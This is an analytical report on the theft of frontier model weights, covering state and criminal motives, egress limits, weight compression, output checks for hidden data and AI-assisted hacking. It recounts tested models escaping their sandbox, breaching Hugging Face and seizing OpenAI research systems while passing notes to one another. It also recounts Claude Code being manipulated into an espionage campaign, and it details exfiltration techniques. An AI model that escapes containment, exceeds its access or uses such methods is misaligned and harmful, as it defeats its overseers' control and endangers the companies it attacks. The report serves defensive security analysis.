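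The gap between companies' internal and public models may be growing. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios in November 2026, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Banerjee thinks stealing such a model would have decent value if it significantly sped up the thief's own research. If OpenAI were using an unreleased model that made its research five times faster, a country that stole it could in principle speed up its own research just as much and overtake the leader.

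Tighter checks on customers also make theft more attractive by comparison, as Anthropic expects. Verifying customers, keeping records of their requests and blocking distillation all make it harder to use a model without its safeguards, as ai.rud.is explains, and a state that steals the weights avoids all three. Anthropic now summarizes its models' reasoning before showing it to users and, on Fable 5, paraphrases much of the text the model writes between actions. When Anthropic trained other models on the resulting transcripts, those models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, though results in biology were mixed.

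The advisory recommends going further by subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers get, without telling them. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers too. Even the possibility of altered answers would hurt distillers, because they could no longer trust their training data, whereas a thief who took the weights themselves would not have this problem.

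Customer checks have probably added little to the motive for theft so far, because users have found ways around them. ASIS, an association for security professionals, cites a congressional report which found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after American labs tightened their controls. Anthropic calls its own distillation defenses "not yet highly robust", and Moonshot allegedly distilled Fable 5, the model those defenses protect.

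Unreleased models are likely to matter more. Suppose, for example, that stealing Developer A's public model would advance a state by 12 months, distilling it by 8, and using the best open-weight model by 6. Theft then adds 4 months over the best substitute. If Developer A makes distillation nearly useless, the state falls back on the open-weight model and theft adds 6 months. If Developer A also has an unreleased model that would advance the state by 18 months, stealing that one adds 12 months over the open-weight model.

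Open-weight models may not limit the reward for long, either. If the advisory is right, Moonshot built its open Kimi models partly with answers from American ones. Blocking distillation would then make the open models worse too, and a state would have more to gain from theft. This isn't a good reason for a developer to release a dangerous model or stop checking its customers, but a developer that closes these routes needs to protect its weights better at the same time.

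### Why a state might still hold back

A state with too few chips can't make full use of a stolen model, because running copies of it and the experiments they propose takes chips. Banerjee, for example, doubts that Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. Russia would probably struggle to run a frontier research program for the same reason, though it could still use a few copies for hacking or intelligence analysis.

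Stolen models also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on its capability index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, well before the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. If a stolen model is 8 months ahead of the thief's alternatives at the old pace, and those alternatives start improving twice as fast, its lead lasts 4 months. This is a strong argument against stealing a model to sell it, but a weaker one against stealing it for research, because the thief can use those 4 months to build something better. A spy who still has access could also copy the model's successor.

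Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the United States discovers the theft and responds with sanctions and tighter limits on chip exports, which would cost the state $20 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, more than the $3 billion expected gain from a six-month advance, so the state should not steal the model. But if the model would move the state forward by two years, the expected gain rises to $12 billion and the threat no longer deters it. The threat is also a weaker deterrent if the state thinks it can avoid detection. Banerjee notes that a developer could train its model to give a specific response to a secret passphrase, then test any suspicious public service for that response. A government could avoid that test by running its copy in private.

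China may do well enough by following closely behind the leaders without stealing. Its companies already offer capable models at low prices, and its government has agreed to hold talks on AI with Washington, which could collapse if a theft were discovered. A lag of some months does little harm to a country that mainly wants economic growth. Following becomes riskier if AI makes research much faster, because the same lag then leaves a country further behind. It also depends on leaders continuing to release models that others can learn from.

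A government might also be waiting for a better model to steal. Banerjee suggests that a thief may get only one chance, because the victim would tighten its security after a theft, though weak security could allow several thefts. A government with only one chance would waste it by stealing today's model when next year's might do twice as much research. In that case, the lack of any known theft of frontier weights would be poor evidence that governments have little motive to steal them. A patient intelligence service would put its people and software in place now and copy the weights later, perhaps well into Developer A's 24 months.

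A state with plenty of chips already seems to have a strong motive for standard operations against American developers, because they are cheap enough that even a modest advance would cover their cost. The case for a top-priority operation depends on whether the state's leaders believe that AI is speeding up research and on how far the leading labs' private models have moved ahead of their public ones, and both factors currently favor theft.

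### Thieves other than states

Criminals care about what they can sell. Banerjee suggests that another country might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights but doubts that they are worth that much. At that price, even a 5 percent chance of success would be worth $5 million, five times the largest budget RAND assumes for a criminal syndicate. But criminals would have difficulty finding a buyer that has enough chips, has no spies of its own, and trusts them.

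A rival company would have the chips and staff to use the weights, but it would risk prosecution and ruin if an employee talked. Activists might publish a stolen model because they think everyone should have it, whereas a state would rarely want to publish one. Activists are less likely than a state to succeed, but one successful theft would give the weights even to governments and companies that had decided not to steal them.

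## How file size and outgoing bandwidth limit a theft

Anyone who wants Developer A's model, whether a spy agency or an activist, has to get 2 terabytes out of the company's control. A thief who wants a password needs to move only a few bytes. A thief who copies weights over a network has to keep a very large transfer going until it finishes, and the company may catch it at any point along the way. That is the defender's one physical advantage, and a simple formula gives its size:

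time = file size ÷ (compression factor × rate that escapes notice)

The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. The rate at which the thief can send data without being noticed is usually far below the connection's top speed.

At 10 megabytes a second, copying Developer A's file out takes about 2.3 days, so a theft could start on a Friday evening and finish before staff return on Monday morning. At 100 kilobytes a second it takes about 231 days, or about 23 if the thief can compress the file tenfold. To make the transfer last longer than Developer A's 24 months, the company would have to limit the rate at which a thief can send data unnoticed to below about 32 kilobytes a second. If the thief can compress the file tenfold, the limit falls to about 3 kilobytes a second, roughly a page of text every second.

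An egress limit caps how much data may leave a data center in a given time, and it works even if nobody detects the theft. If only 10 gigabytes can leave in a day, a thief can't send out more than that over the network, however many zero-days they have. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt described a strong version in which the building has a single entrance for people and cables, several independent devices count the outgoing data, and the cables can't physically carry more than a set rate. Greenblatt, who is not a security expert, gave such a scheme about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing attackers to break in physically, and about a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defense.

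By May 2025, Anthropic had "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth. It expected to lower them over time until stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker with deep access to its systems. Setting the limits also required the company to learn what data was leaving those systems, which helped it detect intruders.

### How far a thief can shrink the file

Companies often compress their models two- to fourfold to make them cheaper to run, and the compressed model has to run quickly without further processing. A thief can compress the model further, even if this badly damages it, and repair it later with more training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more compression this allows.

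Researchers replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of patterns, then retrained the restored model to recover what it had lost. They tried this on two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2 family, which normally use 16 bits per weight, and measured the results with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on MMLU.

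| Model | Bits per weight after compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The small model lost 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight, while the larger one lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, about half of its margin over guessing. Part of the difference may come from the retraining, since the small model got a billion tokens and the larger one got 50 million. Brown and colleagues also found that the weights of a 70-billion-weight Llama model stayed close to the originals when compressed 160-fold, to 0.1 bits each, but they did not test whether that model still worked. A good exam score also does not show that a compressed model can still carry out weeks of research.

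Developer A already stores its weights at 8 bits each, so reducing them to 1.15 bits would shrink the file about sevenfold. At 100 kilobytes a second, the theft would then take 33 days. The tenfold compression mentioned above would mean 0.8 bits per weight, which falls between a setting that lowered the small model's score slightly and one that lowered it by 8 points.

To estimate theft times, Brown and colleagues imagined an attacker who has reached unencrypted weights on a server but can't carry a drive out of the building. The company inspects its outgoing traffic, so the data has to leave inside the model's normal answers to accounts the attacker controls. The model has 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, and the attacker compresses it 32-fold. The attacker has up to 200,000 accounts, can use up to a tenth of the data they receive, and runs a 0.1 percent risk of detection each day.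 The top of those ranges gives these results:

| What each account receives in a day | Time for the full file | Time when compressed | Chance of finishing unnoticed, full file | Chance when compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% | 99.6% |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | 99% | Over 99.9% |

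Sending each account one image per day speeds up the theft 51-fold, more than the compression does. A developer could therefore slow a theft considerably by generating images and voice on separate machines, so that the servers holding the language model's weights send out only text.

The last two columns depend heavily on the assumed risk of detection. If that risk were 1 percent a day instead of 0.1 percent, the chance of finishing the compressed text-only theft unnoticed would fall from 83 to 15 percent. Brown and colleagues also assume the daily risk stays the same however much data the attacker sends, which probably underestimates the risk of detection for the fastest thefts.

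One of the three defenses that Brown and colleagues tested was training a model to resist compression. In a small model, this made compression only 3 to 10 percent harder, which would add a couple of days at most to a 23-day theft. Another defense keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's behavior, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. An attacker can undo much of this by converting each piece to a standard form. Brown and colleagues easily recovered a working layer this way, though rebuilding a whole model was much harder.

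They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding one took a tenth of a second, and it survived a short period of further training without errors, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark doesn't slow the transfer, but Developer A could use it to identify which data center had leaked if it ever got to examine the stolen copy.

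### Why a busy service needs a loose limit

A limit on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic customers need. In *Text compression can be used to help secure model weights*, Rinberg (2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. With a limit set at that daily volume, a thief would need about a day to copy out the model. A commenter on the post put both figures at 1 to 10 terabytes, counting the text per data center, which gives a similar answer.

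Greenblatt's proposal instead assumed that a developer's best model would send out about as much data in total as its weights contain. Greenblatt called this a "core assumption" in a discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If Developer A's customers received a terabyte a day, they would get 730 terabytes over 24 months, or 365 times the size of the model. For a popular model, the assumption now looks badly wrong, at least before any compression of the text.

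Text compresses well. Greenblatt suggested keeping a weaker model, one whose theft the company could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected area. The weaker model predicts each next word, and the protected side sends only the information needed to correct the prediction. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used this method to compress real chatbot conversations to about 9 percent of their original size without losing a word. When they first had the large model rewrite its answers more briefly, answers to math problems shrank to between 3 and 4 percent.

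Another experiment used a version of the game Twenty Questions, in which a small model drafts an answer and the large one replies to ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits leave the protected area. On the harder tests, this fixed between 7 and 38 percent of the problems that the small model had got wrong but the large one could solve. Much of the gain on easier tests came from the small model checking its own work, so the method can't yet replace full answers.

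Suppose Developer A sends out a terabyte of text a day and compresses it to 9 percent of its original size. It can then lower its limit on outgoing data to 90 gigabytes a day, and a thief who took over the whole connection would need 22 days instead of 2 to send out the weights. But if the thief compresses the weights sevenfold, the 22 days fall to about 3, so compressing the text mostly offsets the thief's compression.

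These are worst cases, because customers would complain if their answers stopped arriving. A thief who could use only 1 percent of the 90 gigabytes without anyone noticing would need about 320 days, even with sevenfold compression. The limit is most useful when the company also watches for smaller leaks, since a thief then has to go slowly to avoid getting caught.

Copying the model to many data centers makes a limit harder to keep. If Developer A spreads its terabyte a day evenly over ten sites, each can have a limit of 100 gigabytes a day. Stealing the uncompressed file from one site would then take at least 20 days, but a thief inside all ten could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 2 days. The same problem arises within a site, where 10,000 servers that each leak 100 kilobytes a second would together send out the whole file in 33 minutes. A limit therefore has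 to cover the total data leaving every place that holds the weights, including sites that belong to cloud companies.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer can also reduce how much of the permitted traffic a thief can use. A language model chooses each token using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Rerunning the same model with the same input and seed should produce almost the same answer, apart from small rounding differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses this to check whether someone has altered an answer to carry hidden data.

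The theft can be modeled as a game. The attacker controls the server and receives a random string of bits that represents the weights. To win, the attacker must send an answer that the checker accepts and that lets an outside accomplice reconstruct the entire string. A checker counts as secure if it rarely flags honest answers and the attacker's chance of winning is barely better than guessing.

This limits how much can leak, even if no one foresees the attacker's method. If the checker would accept any of four tokens at some point in an answer, the choice among them can carry at most two bits, and if it would accept only one, that token can carry none. In the experiments, only about 2 percent of tokens could plausibly have come out differently in an honest run.

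On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the checker cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity, while wrongly flagging about 0.01 percent of honest tokens. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would therefore take over 200 days instead of about one. But they assume the weights cannot be compressed. With sevenfold compression, the theft would take about 29 days, or 57 for Developer A's file, which is twice as large.

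Checking answers takes much less computation than producing them, because the checker can process a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token, and it needs only a random sample. If 1 percent of messages carried hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. The larger expense is maintaining a separate server that the attacker hasn't also taken over, logs that nobody can alter, and a sampling method that nobody can predict.

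False alarms would add to the staff's work. A terabyte of text is about 500 billion tokens, so checking that much each day at a 0.01 percent error rate would wrongly flag 50 million tokens a day. Staff would have to look for patterns across accounts and machines, and Rinberg and colleagues do not settle how best to combine the flags. They tested models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, far smaller than Developer A's. Commercial services that use a second model to speed up their answers might also need a modified checker.

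### Confining an internal model

A research model that only staff use can have a much stricter limit on outgoing data. Greenblatt proposed putting researchers' working machines inside the same limited zone as the servers that hold the weights. Experiments, rejected drafts and the model's written reasoning can then stay inside, and only the results people need have to leave.

If 500 researchers at Developer A each sent out a megabyte a day, about the text of two short books, the total would be half a gigabyte a day. A thief who used that entire allowance would need 11 years to send out the uncompressed file, or 400 days with tenfold compression. Four hundred days is still less than 24 months, but a thief using even half the allowance would probably disrupt the researchers' work enough for someone to notice. Developer A would have to move larger files, such as a new version of the model for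 a second site, on encrypted physical media, as in the draft SL5 standard.

The AI 2027 scenario relies on this kind of defense. After China steals one of its models, the leading American company closes many of the fast connections out of its data centers, so that stealing the next model, a file of about 10 terabytes, would take more than three months. One researcher who had commented on the scenario before its release later became less optimistic about upload limits, because developers seemed to be moving toward smaller models trained with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and because higher compression looked possible. The researcher's best guess was that China would also have stolen one of the company's next two models.

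The results from Brown and colleagues give some support to the worry about compression, but the evidence on model size weighs against it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and the commenter on Rinberg's post cites Elon Musk's figures of 3 trillion for Grok-4 and 6 trillion for Grok-5. If the largest models keep growing, a given bandwidth limit will delay a thief for longer.

### When size offers no protection

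The formula applies only to data that leaves over a network. An insider with a portable drive that writes 2 gigabytes a second could copy Developer A's model in about 17 minutes. In an authorized transfer in May 2025, an OpenAI representative carried the weights of the company's o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked briefcases, because the supercomputer there had no outside connection.

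A compromised supplier could also get around the limit. The company that makes the device enforcing the limit could build in a way to switch it off. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights can't be more secure than the cloud provider whose machines hold them.

A thief doesn't always need to move the whole file. If they already have an encrypted backup of the weights, they need only the key, which is typically 32 bytes. A thief who already has the base model may need only the changes that later training made to it. Some fine-tuning methods store those changes in a separate file, which Rinberg puts at 10 to 200 megabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second, a 200-megabyte file would take about half an hour to transfer.

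Instead of copying the weights out, an intruder could run the model without its safeguards on Developer A's own chips. Greenblatt considers this less harmful than a full theft. Developer A can end it by shutting off access, as with stolen credentials, but until then the intruder needs to send out only the model's answers.

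## How AI strengthens attackers

Before outsiders can transfer the weights, they have to find a way into the company and move from machine to machine, collecting credentials along the way. AI agents, which are models that can run commands and act on the results, now do much of this work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed public account of how attackers use AI. Anthropic can see what attackers ask Claude to do, so its investigators often watch an operation from the attacker's side. They see only operations that use Anthropic's models, and they chose the most notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026, so the cases are not typical attacks.

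### Which stages AI speeds up

| Stage | What attackers have used AI for | What still limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Searching 1.8 million phone apps for passwords and keys left in the code | Somebody has to have left a working key exposed |
| Finding flaws | Studying a product's software around the clock and testing attacks on a copy | They need a copy, which is hard to get if a company built the software for itself |
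| Moving through a network | Going from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | They need a first foothold, and any step may set off an alarm |
| Sorting stolen data | Organizing hundreds of gigabytes from mailboxes and servers | A person has to decide what is worth having |

AI's help with sorting through data is least useful to someone stealing model weights, because the weights are enormous and hard to mistake for anything else. It is much more useful to someone searching years of staff messages for algorithmic secrets.

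According to Anthropic, people still choose the targets, decide how to profit from a break-in and review the results. In several of the most serious cases a person directed every step, so more autonomous attacks aren't necessarily more damaging. Autonomy mainly lets one person run many more operations at once.

### A state campaign run mostly by an agent

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first known cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The attackers manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into attacking about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

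If Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people did the rest, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many intrusions. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work and people had to check its results.

The group took a large risk by using an American company's model, because Anthropic could watch what it was doing and close its accounts. A state running stolen weights would not face that risk.

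### What the strongest models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks for them to attack. One simulation requires 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed AISI's second simulation, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by July 2026 both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could take over such networks consistently.

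These simulations leave out much of what makes real intrusions hard. They start after the attacker has got onto the network, and AISI notes that they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Mythos Preview failed in seven of its ten attempts without consequence, but at a company with working alarms, the first failure might have ended the operation.

The evidence on finding new flaws is more mixed. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-days in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices, during a test by the security firm Irregular. In another test, Mythos built a web browser attack that worked more reliably than the best previous human attempts.

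But when the consulting firm Booz Allen gave nine frontier models a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, all nine scored zero. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that the firm also said Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it, and that the firm did not reconcile the two statements. All the models did well on flaws that testers had planted. Tests with planted flaws are therefore a poor guide to how well a model would do against software that professionals have already checked.

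US Senator Mark Warner has given a more alarming account, in which Mythos broke into classified systems, while some experts think the threat is overstated. These views conflict less than they seem to. A model that can take over a simulated corporate network could plausibly take over a real one, even a classified one, if testers let it start inside. But classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so an outside attacker would first have to find a way in. Warner's account is therefore a good reason to doubt that a network is safe once an intruder is inside, but it is weaker evidence that Mythos could get into an isolated network from outside. A thief would need to do that if Developer A isolated its weights.

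### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best evidence of what these models can do to real companies is a July 2026 incident that no human attacker directed. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, and had made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Their virtual machines were supposed to have no internet access, but the models got out, broke into Hugging Face, and then took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

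OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to a model it had built only for internal research, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part. The models were looking for answers to the test. On July 10 they found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and by July 12 they had administrator control over several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They also copied some private test data. Between July 13 and July 19 they went back to attacking OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

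Epoch AI counts at least three zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that the models exploited across the two companies' systems, two of them on the same day. RAND's experts gave a criminal syndicate a 60 to 80 percent chance of finding and using a single zero-day. If an operation needed three and the chances were independent, a syndicate would have a 22 to 51 percent chance of finding and using them all.

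The models had advantages that an outside attacker would not have had. They started inside OpenAI's network and used a very large amount of computing power. The one that did most of the damage was an internal prototype, which OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted, according to OpenAI (2026). The publicly available versions have stronger safeguards against this kind of attack, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*. A malicious employee would have similar advantages, so the incident is more relevant to insider theft than to an outside attack.

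The models were not stealthy. They left each other messages in shared software, and their heavy activity took the software down on July 4. Even so, 54 days passed between their first unauthorized internet access, on May 26, and the alert on July 19 that led OpenAI to investigate properly, slightly longer than Microsoft took to find Russian hackers in its executives' email. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how serious it was. By the time OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models, Hugging Face had already announced it.

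The models took over a cluster that ran virtual machines, but controlling that cluster is not the same as having the weights. OpenAI's responses nevertheless include tighter control of access to weights. A human thief with an equally capable agent would have had the same 54 days to look for the weights.

### Criminals, students and a lone activist

Few attackers have a model that strong. In all but one of Anthropic's cases, the attackers used models from its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, which are weaker than Mythos. The exception was a case of distillation. The weaker models still let small groups run operations that once required a large team.

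One group, which Anthropic connects to the Russian hackers who read Microsoft's email, targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security products began detecting the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it evaded detection. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by forcing them to build new tools, but this group had automated most of that work.

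A French-speaking activist working alone targeted 42 organizations linked to European politics and breached at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about 50 organizations. The group's automated search for flaws in network equipment found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. RAND's experts had estimated that a lone professional had a 20 to 40 percent chance of finding and using one.

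Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. That is half the size of Developer A's weights file, so criminals can move files on that scale when there is no effective limit on outgoing data.

The case closest to weight theft involved a Russian-speaking criminal who used to attack hotel booking sites. After stealing keys from one AI vendor, the criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to try to get access to an unreleased Claude model. Every route to the model failed, and Anthropic says the attacker never got into its systems. Even if one had worked, the criminal could have used the model but would not have had its weights. But the case shows that criminals now want unreleased models, and that AI lets a single criminal try many companies in a week.

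Speed of this kind helps most when the attacker can use a breach of any of several targets. If each of 30 companies has an independent 2 percent chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is 45 percent. Only Developer A has Developer A's model, but if 30 suppliers have some access to its systems, a thief can attack all of them and needs to breach only one. AI therefore makes a developer's smaller suppliers more dangerous to it, even if none of them holds the weights.

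### Faster and cheaper, but not new

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in late November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents reported by organizations in several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Part of the increase may come from victims getting better at recognizing AI agents. On November 3, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploit many more flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

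The FBI issued its own warning on December 5. According to Newsweek, the agency said AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

The NCSC also gave the strongest reason not to be alarmed by these figures. It reported that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the tools their AI agents used gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. Anthropic similarly found that none of its cases depended on a technique new to defenders. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals. On this view, a company that already handles basic security well faces little new danger.

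That describes the attacks of 2026 accurately, but it depends on which models the attackers had. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to free hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, was about as good at hacking as Claude models released four to seven months earlier. Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol improved so much on earlier models that open models might take longer to catch up with them, but attackers will probably have something comparable eventually.

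The NCSC sounded more worried in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which it published on December 1, a week after its reassuring post. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two models had solved the hardest simulation AISI had built, in which AISI had planted no flaw. The two posts are consistent, because the first describes what attackers were using in the autumn and the second describes what the best models can do.

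"Not new" can mean that a flaw is already known, or only that it belongs to a familiar type. The models that broke into Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws of familiar types. Basic security protects a company against known flaws because the company can install the fix. It helps less against unknown flaws of a familiar type because no fix exists yet, and a thief needs only one working chain of such flaws to steal the weights.

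### Weaknesses in encryption

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models from each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems that online encryption relies on, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. But they moved the target for upgrading their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

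The finding probably doesn't expose an encrypted weights file stored on a disk. Companies normally encrypt stored files with a cipher that uses a single secret key and doesn't rely on problems of this kind. The problems matter for public-key encryption, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line and check each other's identity.

Public-key methods protect weights less directly, though, by securing staff logins, the signatures on approved software and the connections between data centers. An attacker who could forge a login might request the weights like any authorized employee, without decrypting the file. In 2023 the hackers who stole Microsoft's key used it in much this way to read officials' email.

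Attackers could also obtain weights from past transfers. ABC News reports that, according to the National Security Agency, America's adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Suppose Developer A sent its model over an encrypted connection to a second data center, and a state tapped the cable and recorded the transfer. An egress limit would not have helped, because the transfer was authorized. The recording would be useless until the state could break the method that protected the secret key. If that took 10 months, the state would have a working copy during Developer A's 24 months of controlled use, though of an older version than the one Developer A was using by then, and if it took 30, the copy would come too late to affect that period. Developer A could avoid this risk by moving the weights on encrypted drives, as the draft SL5 standard requires for large transfers.

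### Does AI turn a criminal gang into a state?

Measured by headcount, AI could nearly lift an OC3 group to OC4 in RAND's categories. If AI does 80 to 90 percent of the work, a ten-person OC3 group can do the work of 50 to 100 people, and a standard state operation (OC4) has about 100.

Money isn't much of an obstacle either. According to The Decoder, one attempt at AISI's 32-step attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An OC3 budget of $1 million would pay for almost 12,000 attempts with Opus, and an amateur's $1,000 would pay for about 840 with DeepSeek's model. These models are much less likely than Mythos to complete the attack, so model quality would limit a gang more than price would.

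A state operation also has things that a gang can't get from a model:

| What a state can draw on | What a gang has | What AI adds for the gang |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people for a standard operation, 1,000 for a top-priority one | About 10 people | Most of the routine work |
| A large stock of zero-days | A few | More zero-days, mainly in products it can get and test |
| Access to targets prepared over years | No access at the start | A faster search for a way in |
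| Legal powers and intercepted communications | Neither | Nothing |
| Agents it can place, and relatives it can threaten | Money for bribes | Help choosing whom to approach |
| Years in which to stay hidden | Several months | Speed, often with more noise |

AI therefore lifts a gang to about OC4 for ordinary hacking, but not for the whole operation. In a made-up example, a theft from Developer A needs three independent steps. The gang has a 50 percent chance of getting a foothold, a 30 percent chance of breaking into the servers, and a 20 percent chance of winning over an employee who can approve access, so its overall chance is 3 percent. If AI raises the first two chances to 90 and 80 percent, the overall chance rises to 14 percent, almost five times as high. Even if AI made the first two steps certain to succeed, the overall chance would be only 20 percent unless the gang found a way around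 the employee.

An insider, the other kind of OC3 attacker, may gain more from AI, because an agent can supply the hacking skills that a disgruntled researcher usually lacks. The Hugging Face incident shows how far an agent can get when it starts on the inside. Developer A should therefore worry about which agents its staff can run near the weights, as well as which people have access.

As OC3 attackers get stronger, an SL3 grade also implies less protection. By Dean's definition of that level, Developer A has a 54 percent chance of surviving 12 attempts in 24 months. If AI doubles each attempt's chance of success to 10 percent, the chance of survival falls to 28 percent, even if Developer A's security stays the same. AI also makes attempts cheaper, so there would probably be more than 12.

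AI adds less to an OC5 operation, because the most capable states already have skilled hackers. It can't give a newly hired agent years of trust among colleagues, and it can't recreate an intercept that a state set up a decade ago. It also doesn't shorten the transfer of the weights much, so an intruder who takes over a system in three hours may still need months to copy the file out unnoticed.

AI could still affect how many such operations a state runs. If agents take over most of the routine work, the same experts can take part in more operations. The state may then run a top-priority operation against a developer that wasn't important enough for one in 2024, even if the developer's model has not become more valuable.

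## How AI strengthens defenders, and which side is gaining

The agents that do routine work for a state's hackers can also do it for Developer A's security team. Unlike an outsider, the team can also read its own source code, attack its own systems without worrying about setting off alarms, and use Developer A's strongest model before anyone else has it.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find flaws in that software before attackers had a model as good. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude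 Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them.

Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but the true wait is longer if that average leaves out flaws that are still unpatched.

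Maintainers had received 1,596 reports across all severities by May 22 and made 97 fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). By the end of November, the program had counted 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, of which 629 were patched, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). If the two tallies count the same thing, the patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, while the number of unpatched flaws tripled to about 4,500. Maintainers made about 20 fixes a week between those dates. At that pace, they would need more than four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

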